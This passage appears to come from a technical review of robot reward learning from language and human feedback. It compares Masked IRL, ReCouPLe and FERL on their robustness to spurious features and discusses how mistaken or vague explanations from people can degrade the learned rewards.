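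The experiments used up to five features, each of which a simulated person could like, dislike or ignore, giving 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained one reward model on 40 of these preferences and tested it on new trajectories with the objects in new places. They also fine-tuned it on 30 other preferences. A model that received the instruction but had no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

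They also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero instead of using a penalty. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. With the GPT-4o masks, the penalty version still beat the model without a mask. The model can't recover a number that has been set to zero, but demonstrations can outweigh a penalty if they strongly suggest that the number matters.

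Vague instructions produced worse masks. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers which object the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The table gives the precision and recall of the masks for instructions about a single feature. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept.

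| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o never discarded a relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. Keeping an irrelevant number is fairly harmless, because it only leaves part of the reward unprotected against spurious cues. Clarifying the vague instructions removed many of the irrelevant numbers, but it also made GPT-4o discard slightly more of the relevant ones, which is the more dangerous mistake. Even so, the clarified instructions led to better rewards on new preferences.

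Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose the best of a fixed set of test trajectories. These choices lost 59.4% less true reward with perfect masks than with no mask, and 44.8% less with masks from GPT-4o, so errors in the masks removed about a quarter of the benefit. But choosing from a fixed set is only mild optimization, and training a policy on the reward might expose errors that these trajectories don't.

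A mask also doesn't specify how the reward should use the numbers it keeps. A reward for keeping the gripper away from the laptop needs both their positions, but it could still learn the signed distance instead of the absolute one, as the Feeding reward did. The method also needs a state with separate numbers for separate things. If the robot sees only a camera image, no single pixel represents the drying rack.

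### Reasons attached to preferences

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues (a different team) tested on cubes with swapped colors, adds reasons to preferences instead of instructions to demonstrations. A language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A trajectory's reward is φ·θ, where φ is its learned embedding. The part of φ along the reason's direction is

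φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and the rest of φ is φ⊥. The two parts of the reward are then r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.

Suppose a person prefers a trajectory that picks up a large red cube to one that picks up a small blue cube, "because the cube is larger". The first trajectory has r∥ = 1 and r⊥ = 3, and the second has 0 for both. Under an ordinary reward model, the total difference of 4 gives the first trajectory a 98% chance of being preferred, so training has little left to change. ReCouPLe counts only the difference in r∥, which gives a 73% chance, so training continues to increase it. The stricter version also adds a penalty of (3 − 0)² = 9 for the difference in r⊥.

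This penalty accounts for most of the benefit. In a version with numerical inputs and two tasks, removing it reduced accuracy on pairs with swapped colors from 87.2% to 72.6%. A standard model trained on both tasks without reasons averaged 71%.

The reason's direction comes from a language model trained on text, so ReCouPLe has to learn for itself what a large cube looks like and which properties of a trajectory to place along that direction. If the larger cube is always red, it could place color there and still explain every preference. Mixing tasks where the larger cube is red with tasks where it is blue works against this, because only size fits the same direction in all of them. The tasks play much the same role as the different environments in IRM, and the reason indicates what they have in common.

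Hwang and colleagues ran another test with the same structure. In a pushing task, they gave the preferred trajectories a blue background and the others a gray one. In a similar task with a wall, they gave the preferred trajectories the gray background and the others the blue one. There were four different reasons for one task and five for the other. The table shows the accuracy after they swapped the backgrounds.

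| Reward model | Push | Push with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Standard, both tasks | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 79.3% | 90.0% |

The strict version treats every difference between the trajectories that the stated reason leaves out as irrelevant. The looser version requires only that the stated reason explain more of the preference than the remainder does. It did better here because some of the omitted differences mattered.

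People don't have to explain every choice. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe correctly ranked 78.3% of the color-swapped pairs for picking up the larger cube. A standard model reached 54.0% when trained on that task alone and 60.0% when trained on two tasks. The main experiments used 1,000 comparisons per task, so explaining a quarter of them would take 250 explanations per task, which is still a lot for one person to write.

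### Missing and mistaken features

None of these methods can use a feature that people never express. FERL comes closest to solving this, because a person only has to notice the robot doing something wrong and push it, but the robot has to make the mistake while someone is watching. With a mask, leaving something out of the instruction can make the learned reward worse. If a person says "Stay away from the laptop" and assumes the robot will also avoid people's faces, GPT-4o may mark the person's position as irrelevant. The penalty then discourages reliance on that position, even if every demonstration kept clear of the person's face. The experiments with vague instructions don't cover this case, because each of those preferences involved only one feature.

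Some features are also hard to show. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which people may recognize without knowing how to teach it with a trace. Constraints are also hard to teach this way because they switch on suddenly instead of falling steadily. For the feature of moving between two objects, the teacher also had to give numerical start and end values for traces.

People may also name a cue instead of the goal. Suppose someone comparing two kitchen recordings prefers one "because the dish is on the rack". The explanation fits every recording, and the person may well believe it. ReCouPLe would train the reward to base the preference on the rack, and the strict version would penalize any contribution from cleanliness. A mask that kept only the rack would have the same effect. The soft penalty in Masked IRL protects against a wrong mask only when the demonstrations contradict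 it, and a reward for racking fits these demonstrations perfectly. An ordinary reward model would have split the weight between the two features, so the wrong explanation produces a worse reward than no explanation would.

The published results give little evidence of how often this would happen. ReCouPLe's reasons came from a script with access to the true reward. In one test, Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 different phrasings, some of which included the cue, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy on the color-swapped pairs rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. But the phrasings with the cue also included the real reason, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person gives only the cue.

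Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people the learned feature, or the behavior it leads to, before the robot uses it. In their user study, participants saw a three-dimensional picture of each feature they had taught. Those who had taught the most accurate features were more confident even before seeing the pictures (p = 0.001), so people seem to have some sense of how well they have taught. A picture could reveal that the robot had learned straight-line distance instead of horizontal distance. It would not help someone who had asked for the wrong feature, because the picture would match what they expected. They would have to see the robot put a dirty dish on the rack to notice that mistake.
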